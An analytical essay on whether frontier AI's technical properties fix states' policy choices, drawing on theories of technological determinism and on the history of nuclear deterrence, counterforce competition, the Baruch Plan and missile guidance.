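# Does the Technology of Frontier AI Decide What States Can Do About It?

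## What it means to say that technology fixes a state's choices

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social or political outcomes. Scholars have argued about it since at least the 1960s, mostly in relation to factories, railways and power stations. Current debates on artificial intelligence and world politics use much the same reasoning, usually without the name, when writers infer what a state must do from a property of the technology. Some hold that AI is so valuable in war and commerce that governments have to race for it or, failing that, sabotage a rival who is ahead. Others conclude that software is too easy to hide for any treaty to work, or that the supply of chips is the only means of control a government really has.

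The claim that a technology fixes a state's choices can mean several things. Take the claim that AI forces the great powers to race. It may mean that the technology makes racing unavoidable, whatever governments would prefer. It may mean only that the technology rules out one alternative. If rivals cannot check on each other, they cannot agree to slow down, though either could still decide to lag behind or shelter under an ally. It may mean that staying out now has greater disadvantages. Or it may mean that the pressure to race results from earlier choices, because AI systems are hard to inspect only because firms and governments built them that way, and they could have built them differently. It is easy to begin by arguing that staying out has greater disadvantages and end by concluding that states have no choice.

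The four claims need different evidence. One state that took another course and lived with the result is enough to refute the claim that a course was unavoidable. The fact that nobody has taken a course does not show that a technology rules it out, since perhaps nobody wanted to take it. Claims that a technology makes a course more or less burdensome are the easiest to defend, because nearly every technology does this to some course, and the dispute is then over how much and for whom. A heavy enough burden does amount to a prohibition, so "option" here means a course whose burdens a state could bear, whether or not it took it. People can still disagree about what a state can bear, and many disagreements about AI policy are of this kind. The claim about earlier choices is compatible with any of the others. A city that grew up around the car may have no cheap way back to dense, walkable streets,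 even though planners chose the roads.

### Strong determinism and the constructivist reply

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) defines strong determinism as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and determines social change. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still has the greater influence. Other writers use "weak" for the lesser claim that technology narrows a society's options but leaves it free to choose among those that remain.

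The strong form has defenders, though many academics treat it as a straw man. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they come in a rough order, and different people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Societies without contact also develop in similar ways. When Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, a nobility and a tax bureaucracy. The three infer that efforts to stop a technology will fail whenever it offers a quick, overwhelming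 economic or military advantage and has no substitute. On their account, nuclear power had substitutes but nuclear weapons did not. They expect any nation that declines AI to fall far behind.

Simultaneous invention is decent evidence that ideas arrive once their prerequisites do, but much poorer evidence about what governments will do with an invention once it exists. Some countries that got the telephone at about the same time ran it as a state monopoly, while others left it to private companies. Barnett and colleagues also concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. That is a small concession in a theory of civilisation, but delay and regulation may be most of a state's policy. The three also have a stake in the argument, since their company, Mechanize, works towards automating the whole economy, and the essay ends with an advertisement for engineers.

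*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, identifies a separate problem with the evidence from isolated societies. If people count only societies that built in stone and kept armies as civilisations, then civilisations converge on stone buildings and armies by definition. Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, was a complex hierarchical society with no writing system. Drago gives a more direct answer in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He grants that technological forces are powerful, but says that people have steered them before, and he wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy. The comparison gives him limited support, because renewables replace fossil fuels by doing the same job, and Barnett and colleagues allow that societies can choose when a close substitute exists.

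Drago's reply has an academic tradition behind it, constructivism, which holds that interests, institutions and beliefs shape both what people build and what effects it has. Constructivists study technologies in detail, and their histories of the bicycle or the aeroplane describe early years full of rival designs, dead ends and people who had no idea what the finished thing would look like. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička follows, compares a new weapon to a door that people choose to open by inventing the weapon and choose again to walk through by adopting it. Jedlička applies this to scenarios in which AI gradually takes power away from humans. In those scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and every feedback loop makes matters worse, which is not how people have behaved in the past.

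He adds that people act on their reading of a situation. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing will withdraw their money and make it fail. A government convinced that a race is unavoidable could start one in the same way, and people would then blame the technology. Dotson (2015) belongs to a line of research on the social processes behind such convictions, which lead people to see a technology as obligatory.

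### Competition as the mechanism

Constructivism has trouble explaining long trends, because detailed histories of who decided what do not account for regularities of that size. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who by 2025 directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, began his doctorate at Cornell, in a leading constructivist department, where he heard that nobody serious was a determinist. In a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had wanted to explain patterns such as Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and the speed with which the German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths after 1945.

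Critics mostly use the label "technological determinism" to dismiss a view, but Dafoe's article *On Technological Determinism* (2015) reclaims it for a family of claims. The claims vary in how far technology develops independently of anyone's wishes, and in how strongly it shapes society. Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford held the most extreme versions, writing of technology almost as if it had a will. What Dafoe calls technological politics is much easier to accept. People pursue political ends by building things, as when the planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the inertia that sunk costs give a system already in place. A reader can accept both technological politics and momentum and still think that the original choice was unconstrained.

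Dafoe argues that determinists and constructivists can both be right, at different scales. Across many societies and long periods, individual decisions average out and a pattern appears. No such pattern is visible in a single cabinet meeting, and Dafoe acknowledges that in a crisis a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. Determinism therefore offers the least guidance on small-scale policy decisions, such as whether a government signs a treaty or bans an export this year.

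Dafoe argues that competition produces the large patterns, through a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. When a new technology appears, most groups are at first free to ignore it. Then one group uses it to become richer or stronger, and the others come under pressure to adopt it or lose resources to groups that have. Dafoe responds to the saying that technology merely opens a door by adding that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A technology can spread this way even if people dislike the result. Farming spread even though, according to evidence he cites, it made the typical person less healthy for a very long time. He treats the mechanism as one case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can include constructivist accounts as other cases.

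The mechanism works only under certain conditions, and a claim about AI can fail on any of them. The advantage must be large, it must arrive before the laggard can catch up or find a substitute, and a rival must be able and willing to press it. Rivals who agree to hold back relieve the pressure on each other while the agreement lasts, so the argument has to address whether agreement is possible. Selection also takes time, and it better explains which states survive than what each one does along the way. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in *No True Scotland*, made a related argument that the path of technical change is easier to trace in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China, because the "economic force field" of capitalism guided it. *No True Scotland* responds that older agrarian societies were hardly static, and that their slower pace may even make the effects of a single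 invention easier to isolate.

Selection by competition should be easiest to see in war, yet military historians have generally avoided the concept of technological determinism, as Walton (2019) observes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*. He adds that they can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. The risk is greatest when they write about "revolutions in military affairs", periods in which new technology supposedly transformed how armies fight. Paying attention to tactics, leadership and the experience of soldiers gives them some protection. Walton also notes that commanders and political leaders often see technology as transformative.

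Trevor Dupuy, an American officer turned military historian, was more sceptical. As the Dupuy Institute presents his analysis, human ingenuity has tended to offset each rise in the lethality of weapons. How well an army absorbs a new weapon has depended on its leaders and on how its country coordinates economic, scientific and military resources. If that is right, two states can get very different value from the same weapon, and an observer can infer little from the weapon alone about what either state had to do.

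### Artefacts that need a political order

In Dafoe's mechanism, the pressure comes from rivals. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, asked whether some technologies also impose conditions even on a state with no rivals. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1980) begins with milder cases, in which a design settles a dispute and a different design would have settled it differently. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, but they let him replace the skilled men who had organised the union. After three years, with the union destroyed, the factory abandoned them. Winner's more famous example is that Robert Moses built bridges on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers off his parkways. This claim rests on a biographer's evidence, and Dafoe calls it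 alleged.

Winner then turns to technologies that seem to leave no such choice. Some people claim that a technology requires a certain political arrangement in practice; others claim only that it is strongly compatible with one, as advocates of solar power do when they link it to local democracy. Winner also asks whether the arrangement holds inside the technical system or in the society around it. His clearest example of a requirement is the atomic bomb, which he argues is so lethal that whoever has it must keep it under a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command, even in a democracy.

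This claim is only about custody of nuclear weapons. It leaves open whether a state builds them, how many it keeps and what it threatens to do with them. Winner also says that democracies must find ways to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into public life, which would make no sense if the bomb determined the character of the regime.

Winner calls the bomb a special case and is less sure about other technologies. Friedrich Engels thought in 1872 that steam-powered mills made strict authority unavoidable under any social system. Karl Marx, writing about the same kind of industry, expected machinery to make the old hierarchy of labour obsolete. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that railways could not run without a hierarchy of managers, but his opponents point to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. Winner does not settle the dispute, but he warns that people who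 accept arguments from practical necessity tend to disregard every other kind of reason. He also says that people have the most choice the first time anyone introduces a technique, before money, equipment and habit have fixed it in place.

### The parts of a frontier AI system

Claims about AI cite properties of quite different things, and the differences matter. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the 2025 interview, Dafoe called "frontier" almost a term of art for large models such as Google's Gemini.

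Everything runs on chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy electricity supply and cooling plant. A model is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. In a training run the chips pass text and other data through the formula, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and shift each number slightly to reduce the error, for weeks or months on end. The amount of processing, or compute, comes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is

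C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to compute an output and four to work out the corrections. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule is only rough. Many current models use just a part of their parameters for each token, and developers often add a long second phase in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards success.

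The training run produces the model weights, a file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. At two bytes per parameter, the invented model's weights fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. It takes about 2 × N operations per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about one thirty-billionth of the training compute. A service with many millions of users will still use a large amount of compute in total. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour. On 10 million tokens it would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the original run.

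A government's ability to control any of this depends a good deal on whether a part is physical and who can see it.

| Part | Physical, or open to copying? | Who can observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Physical: somebody has to make, ship and power every unit | Makers, buyers, customs officers and power companies; satellites can photograph a large site, but a few chips fit in a suitcase |
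| Training run | An event on physical machines; others can repeat it if they have the chips, data and skill | The developer and the owner of the machines; outsiders see little beyond the power the site draws |
| Weights | A file, which anyone with access can copy perfectly | Whoever stores them; copying leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may not notice a theft |
| Inference | Needs physical chips and a copy of the weights | The operator, if the model runs on the operator's machines; otherwise only the user |
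| Fine-tuning | Needs physical chips; the result is another file | The operator, if the customer works through one; otherwise only the person who does it |

A photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. The developer and the cloud company that rents out the machines are best placed to know. A state that wants to find out has to ask them, compel them to disclose it or spy on them.

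Much also depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines and users reach the model over a network, so the operator can keep records, refuse a request or withdraw the service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. The file itself does not determine whether a model is hosted or open, and a hosted model becomes open when the developer publishes its weights. A government that cannot recall a model is therefore constrained by somebody's earlier decision as well as by a property of software. Winner's remark about the first introduction of a technique fits this case closely, because publication ends most of the latitude for choice at once.

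### Putting the claims to the test

The record of what states have done with earlier technologies, and so far with AI, can help in judging a claim that technology fixes a state's choices. The first question in any one case is which property of the technology the claim cites. The property has to be stated definitely enough to be true or false, as in "anyone who has the file can run the model" but not "AI is powerful." The next question is whether the property comes from physics or mathematics, or from a design that somebody chose.

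The next questions are what options the state had and what it chose. Proposals that officials drew up and rejected are good evidence of its options, and so is the conduct of other states in a similar position. Its choice is often a mixture, since a government can build a weapon and negotiate limits on it in the same year.

It is harder to establish whether the property explains the choice. If states that faced the same property chose differently, or one state changed course while the technology stayed the same, then something else influenced the choice, such as an alliance, a budget, the interests of a ministry or a company, or a belief about the enemy. Uniform behaviour is weaker evidence for determinism than it looks, because governments imitate one another and can share a mistake, much like the customers of the bank. The evidence is stronger if the states that held out suffered for it,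 as Dafoe's mechanism predicts, so it is usually most informative to look at what happened to those states.

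## The atomic bomb and nuclear deterrence

Winner's claim about the bomb concerned only its custody, but the theory of the nuclear revolution makes a more ambitious argument about what its owners can do with it. It holds that two states that can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack have nothing to gain from war and little to gain from an arms race. The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form between the late 1970s and 1990. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two of its critics, call it "arguably the dominant model" of what nuclear weapons do in international politics.

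### Why nobody can win

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) begins by distinguishing defence from deterrence. A state that relies on defence makes itself hard to conquer, as France tried to do with the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany. A state that relies on deterrence may be unable to stop an attack, but it threatens a punishment that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Without one, the state's weapons tempt an enemy to strike early.

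Once both rivals have such forces, neither can win an all-out war. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis judges winning by whether a country ends up better off than if it had given in. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than they would have been under Nazi rule, so it made sense for them to fight. After an all-out nuclear war, both sides would be worse off than if they had made any concession that avoided it. The destruction could also come within days or hours, so although limited fighting might stay limited, no government could count on having time to bargain.

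Waltz argues that a country with a secure deterrent no longer needs buffer territory to absorb an invasion, which removes a major cause of war. The closer an attacker comes to a large gain, the closer it comes to provoking retaliation, so only small gains are left to fight for. New weapons also matter less. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another. Since missiles do not, a better American missile leaves the Soviet one as deadly as before, unless someone invents a missile defence that works.

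Nuclear superiority should stop being useful for the same reason. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), a written debate among specialists, collects some of the strongest statements of this view. Waltz called strategic arms races pointless. Jervis held that neither side needed more than a second-strike capability, and that if one side built more, the other could ignore it. Crises should also become rare. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) traces this part of Jervis's argument to psychology. Losses usually hurt people more than equal gains please them, which gives the side defending what it already has an advantage.

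The theory combines two claims. The first, about the weapon, is that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, which depends on physics and on enough weapons surviving. The second is that governments will therefore stop competing, a prediction about people that can fail even if victory is impossible. Jervis wrote of mutual assured destruction that "MAD is a fact, not a policy". On that view, a government may hate being vulnerable, but it cannot change that through its own policy.

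### The peace between the superpowers

The theorists' expectations about war have held up well. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a book attacking the theory, counts no nuclear war since Nagasaki, two conventional wars between nuclear-armed states and a handful of nuclear crises. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), an essay on four books by sceptics, reports that the sceptics concede that major war between nuclear-armed states is unlikely. Nuclear superiority also brought little advantage in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Craig and Amadae (2021) point out in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, their review of Lieber and Press's book of the same name, that the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and still made major concessions to avoid war.

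Whether the bomb caused the peace is harder to settle. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that modern conventional war was frightening enough to deter governments without it, just as anyone who finds life tolerable will avoid a jump from the fifth floor as well as one from the fiftieth. Jervis replied that Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967 won quickly with conventional weapons, so over several decades some government would probably have come to expect a similar victory. Waltz credited the peace partly to there being only two great powers, each of which always knew whom to watch. Jervis seems right that nuclear weapons removed the hope of an easy victory, but the Cold War happened only once, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributed.

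### The American search for a disarming strike

The expectation that arms racing would stop proved much less accurate. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had forces that could absorb an American attack and still destroy the United States. American governments nevertheless spent the next quarter-century on counterforce, meaning weapons and plans for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. They put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a separate target (MIRV), and paid for guidance accurate enough to threaten missiles in concrete silos. At times the navy trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine on patrol, according to Lieber and Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). An anonymous former intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have sunk all of those submarines on a signal. This is one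 person's recollection, but it is consistent with the reported trailing.

Official papers from the period show similar ambitions. Jervis cites a secret 1972 White House memorandum that defined sufficient forces as enough for the United States to come out of a nuclear war in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. That same year, National Security Council staff estimated that, with an improved warhead for the Minuteman missile, an American first strike could leave only 35 Soviet land-based missiles. The estimate did not cover missiles on submarines. According to a State Department assessment four years later, a first strike in the mid-1980s using the planned MX missile could destroy nearly 90 per cent of all Soviet strategic warheads, a "reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike". The Soviet Union had thousands of such warheads by then, so hundreds would have survived.

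The search continued during arms control. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American negotiators sought to cap the number of missiles, where the Soviet Union could outbuild them, while leaving most improvements in quality unrestricted, where the United States was ahead. James Schlesinger, as secretary of defence, told his British counterpart that he liked cruise missiles partly because they made verification harder. In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which Craig and Amadae describe as a turn towards a strategy of fighting and winning a nuclear war.

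### Was the competition a mistake?

Jervis thought the policy made no sense for nuclear weapons. He argued that officials compared how the two countries would stand after a war but forgot to ask whether the "winner" would regret having fought it. They were thinking as they would about conventional war, where such comparisons make sense. Others who accepted the theory blamed the armed services, which preferred offensive missions and large budgets, and the companies that built the weapons.

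Some evidence supports this. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear organisations, gives an example in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book. In 1974 the White House ordered planners to prepare strikes that would spare Soviet cities, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s two officials discovered that the military's targeting staff had defined "city" in a way that meant the strikes would have obliterated the cities anyway. Gerard Smith, who led the American side in the first round of SALT, believed that both countries' armed forces had helped to block a ban on MIRVs.

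Green read some 20,000 pages of archival documents and found less military influence than this account requires. Civilian leaders in three administrations wanted counterforce weapons themselves. They rejected a moratorium on MIRV tests because they feared that Congress would never let them resume testing, even if the Soviet Union cheated. Under Carter, the air force was willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets to keep the B-1 bomber. Sagan's example shows that soldiers could frustrate an order without telling anyone. That matters a great deal for control of the weapons, but it does not explain why presidents kept asking for counterforce.

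If a theorist counts restraint as support for the theory and dismisses the whole competition as an error, no behaviour can count against the theory. Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that a policy which lasts for decades must be rational. Craig and Amadae answer that the United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and defended the refusal on strategic grounds until it abandoned the policy.

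### The arithmetic of a first strike

Lieber and Press doubt that mutual vulnerability was ever as secure as Jervis supposed. In their chronology, the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, could not be sure of retaliating until the early 1960s, and could not assure the destruction of the United States until 1965. A state can protect its forces by hardening them in silos, concealing them at sea or on mobile launchers, or building more of them. A rival can work to counter each method, which is why Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, call deterrence "neither automatic nor permanent".

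Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles in silos and its enemy aims two warheads at each. If every warhead has the same chance *p* of destroying its silo, and one failure does not make another more likely, the expected number of surviving silos is

S = 1,000 × (1 − p)²

| Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 9% | 828 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 2 or 3 |

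The 9 and 90 per cent figures are Lieber and Press's estimates for a warhead from an American submarine in 1985 and in 2017. At 9 per cent the attack is hopeless. Raising a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 80 to 95 per cent cuts its chance of failure from one in five to one in twenty. Both warheads must fail for a silo to survive, so the number of surviving silos falls by a factor of sixteen. Sending a third warhead at 80 per cent would achieve part of this reduction, leaving 8 silos, but would take another 1,000 warheads. MIRVs reduce the number of missiles needed to destroy 960 silos from 2,000 with one warhead each to 200 with ten each.

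These figures overstate the attacker's chances. If the same guidance fault makes both warheads miss, the second adds nothing. In the extreme case, if each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, 200 silos survive instead of 40. Nobody can rehearse an attack of this size. The defender might also launch on warning, so that the warheads hit empty silos, and the figures leave out submarines and bombers. A few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an attack. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom, and three surviving missiles with three warheads each would carry nine.

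Even so, a government that relied only on silos would be in a very different position at the top of the table than at the bottom, and spending could move it from one row to another. Attackers paid for better guidance and for quieter submarines to trail the enemy's. The Soviet Union responded by changing how its submarines operated and, towards the end of the Cold War, by putting missiles on mobile launchers. Mutual vulnerability existed in most years, but it lasted because the side under threat kept paying to maintain it.

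Scholars dispute how far the trend has gone since then. In the exchange *New Era or New Error* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. This objection weakens the broadest reading of Lieber and Press's argument more than the argument itself, because they expect the strongest states to be able to protect their forces and weaker states to struggle.

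### Competition for political advantage

Green accepts that the balance was delicate, but he puts more weight on the political gains American leaders hoped to get from it. Counterforce could reassure NATO allies who doubted that Washington would risk its own cities for theirs. It could also make the Soviet Union divert money to protecting its missiles, and might make Moscow more cautious or readier to compromise. For this to work, the Soviet Union only had to worry about its future ability to retaliate, even if neither side could escape the stalemate. The race also suited American strengths, because the United States was better at turning technology into weapons than at raising the resources to build them in large numbers, so it competed on quality and tried to limit how many each side had.

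Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory of the nuclear revolution, makes the most detailed reply in the debate that Talmadge and colleagues published. He finds that the officials in Green's documents often praised accurate missiles but seldom worked out how much they would reduce the damage to the United States. A modest reduction would give little leverage, because the remaining damage would still far outweigh anything at stake. Fiona Cunningham adds that the leaders Green studied never explained how they expected to get their way in a crisis while the Soviet Union could still destroy several American cities. Green answers that busy officials do not write like strategists and that much of the best analysis is still classified. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, argues that Green attacks a straw man.

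The two sides disagree less than their book titles suggest. Glaser concedes, reluctantly by his own account, that American forces gave the Soviet Union good reason to doubt that it would remain able to retaliate after a first strike, which the theory had not allowed for. Green concedes that stalemate persisted throughout the Cold War and that American leaders repeatedly said so. From the 1960s, the bomb seems to have made it impossible for either superpower to win an all-out war. Both still had wide latitude in how much to arm, and their decisions depended on alliances, budgets and what each believed about the other.

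China's record supports this. For decades it kept a small arsenal meant only for retaliation, and Cunningham finds that successive Chinese leaders either did not see the benefits of nuclear competition or did not value them much. Green admits that his theory cannot explain Chinese policy during the Cold War. China's record is not a perfect test of the nuclear revolution either, since its forces were never large enough for assured destruction. China has recently begun to expand its arsenal. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected it to grow from about 350 deployed warheads to about 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Green's theory can explain a larger and better-protected arsenal. Craig and Amadae would attribute it to American policy, because they expect China to protect its forces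 if the United States tries to make them vulnerable.

### The Baruch Plan

These explanations all assume that rival arsenals exist. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its government offered to give it up on certain conditions. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because most of the steps toward a bomb are also steps toward a power station. The committee proposed that an international authority own or manage the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and any reactor that could make bomb material. A government that ran one of these facilities on its own would be breaking the rules whatever purpose it gave, and other governments would have some warning before it had a weapon.

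President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning bombs and destroying all existing ones first, setting up controls afterward, and keeping the veto. In December the commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

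The scheme was technically conceivable because making a bomb took large plants and a scarce raw material, which an authority could own and guard. It might not have worked against a determined cheat, but nobody tried it. The governments quarrelled over who would take the first risk and who could block a punishment. Technology made the quarrel worse, since American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after handing over their plants, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned how. But Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and many people in Washington did not want to give up the monopoly. More generous terms might have failed too, because whether Stalin could have tolerated the consequences of accepting depended on his regime and its fears rather than on the physics of the bomb.

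### The conditions that deterrence needs

The general deterrence argument is that two rivals will not attack each other, and gain nothing from extra weapons, once each can inflict losses greater than anything the other could win and no surprise attack can take that ability away. Nuclear weapons only partly met these conditions. Anyone who applies the argument to another technology, as some now do to AI, has to show that the conditions hold there.

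Rivals need a visible threshold so that each knows when the other can retaliate. A nuclear test is hard to hide, and American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test of 1949 within days. But even possession can be ambiguous, as with Israel, which has never declared its arsenal. It is even harder to tell when a state has enough weapons to be sure of retaliating, because that depends on how an attack on it would go.

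The weapon also has to be countable. Missiles, silos and submarines are large, distinct objects, and a government that knows how many there are can estimate how many would survive a first strike. Lieber and Press argue that American analysts had accurate estimates of Soviet forces even in the late 1950s, when politicians were alarmed about a "missile gap" that did not exist. But knowing the number of weapons is not enough to judge how hard they are to find. Glaser acknowledges that the unclassified Cold War literature made Soviet submarines look much safer than they were.

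Above all, the ability to retaliate has to survive the attack. Besides missiles, this requires someone alive with the authority to give the order and a way for the order to reach the crews. During the Cold War, specialists thought the command and communications system might be the weakest part of the American deterrent, and the United States had to develop ways to get a launch order through even under the worst conditions.

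## Missile guidance and the know-how of bomb-making

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie followed strategic missile guidance through a succession of weapons, including missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. He argued that this accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. In his account, laboratories, armed services and strategists had to create a demand for it, and they could have asked for something else. In 1995, he and Graham Spinardi, his colleague at Edinburgh, challenged the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They studied what it took to make nuclear weapons, which most writers on deterrence take as given.

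### How a missile steers itself

An intercontinental missile fires its main engines for only the first few minutes of a half-hour flight. After that the warhead coasts, so the guidance system has to get the warhead's speed and direction right before the engines stop. Inertial guidance does this without any outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. Gyroscopes, spinning wheels that resist turning, hold a small platform steady while the missile pitches and rolls around it. Accelerometers on the platform measure how hard the engines are pushing in each direction. A computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity and the velocities to get position, and cuts the engines when the warhead is on a path that will carry it to its target.

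Small errors in a missile's speed matter a great deal. At a range of 10,000 kilometres, an error of one centimetre per second in a speed of about seven kilometres per second moves the point of impact by roughly 60 metres. An accelerometer that is wrong by six millionths of the acceleration due to gravity causes that speed error if the engines burn for three minutes. Accelerometers also cannot distinguish gravity from other accelerations, so the computer needs a separate estimate of gravity along the missile's path. In the late 1940s the physicist George Gamow thought this ruled out inertial navigation over long distances. Charles Stark Draper, who ran a guidance laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treated it as an engineering problem, and in 1953 his equipment guided a bomber from Massachusetts to Los Angeles.

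Whether such precision is worth the money depends on the target. A one-megaton warhead that lands two kilometres from the centre of a city still destroys the city, but a concrete silo will survive unless the explosion is very close. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the miss distance does as much against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

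### The demand for accuracy

Polaris, the American navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, entered service in 1960. It was mainly meant for retaliation against cities, so a miss of a mile did not matter much, and its managers cared more about getting a reliable weapon to sea quickly than about accuracy. Polaris was awkward for the air force because a deterrent hidden under the ocean made missiles in fixed silos look less necessary. But Polaris could not destroy hardened Soviet forces, so the air force had an institutional reason to pay for precision as well as a strategic one. By the late 1980s it had the MX, which was supposed to land within about 100 metres of its target half the time.

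Soviet designers began with heavier warheads and bigger rockets, and for years they made up for poorer guidance with explosive power. Western analysts estimated that the SS-9 missile of the 1960s carried a warhead of around 20 megatons, when the American Minuteman II carried little more than one. The Soviet navy also deployed, several years before the American navy, a submarine missile that took a sighting on a star to correct for uncertainty about the submarine's position and heading at launch. Airlines bought inertial navigation too, but they wanted reliable equipment that was cheap to run. Once the error was down to about a mile for each hour of flight, they had little reason to pay for greater accuracy.

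*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), a collection of essays, makes the argument more general. A technology may be the best available because people adopted it early and kept improving it, while its rivals got neither money nor attention. Expectations can have the same effect. Moore's law, one of the regularities Dafoe wanted to explain, came true partly because chip companies planned their research and investment around it. MacKenzie does not think belief is enough by itself, since many confident predictions about technology have failed.

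His argument about missiles requires that a different demand led to a different weapon, not just that people made decisions along the way. Polaris is good evidence for him, because the same country, with the same physics and many of the same engineers, built it for a different purpose and accepted a much larger error. Later events support him less. In 1990 the American navy deployed Trident II, which could destroy silos, and by then Soviet missiles had also become far more accurate. Dafoe's mechanism would predict this convergence, although it took thirty years. Green's archival research also found civilian leaders asking for counterforce weapons, so rivalry between the services cannot have been the only source of demand. A state did need either precision or enormous warheads to attack silos, but it could choose not to plan for such attacks. China, which wanted only to retaliate, managed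 for decades without comparable accuracy.

### Disputes over test results

Even the engineers' accuracy figures were open to argument. The United States test-fired its long-range missiles from California to the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, through a part of the Earth's gravitational field that no test had crossed. Critics said small errors in the gravity maps could shift every warhead in the same direction. Defenders of the missiles thought satellite measurements had dealt with this. Neither side could settle the matter, because the United States could not test-fire missiles along the route to the Soviet Union. James Schlesinger, a strong supporter of counterforce, told Congress in 1974 that nobody would really know what accuracy to expect in a war.

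The accuracy of Soviet missiles was even harder to judge, because American analysts could observe the tests but did not know exactly where the Soviet crews had been aiming. In 1985 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reportedly concluded that the SS-19, a missile that had caused much of the alarm about American silos, was considerably less accurate than the agency had thought. The Pentagon's intelligence agency disagreed.

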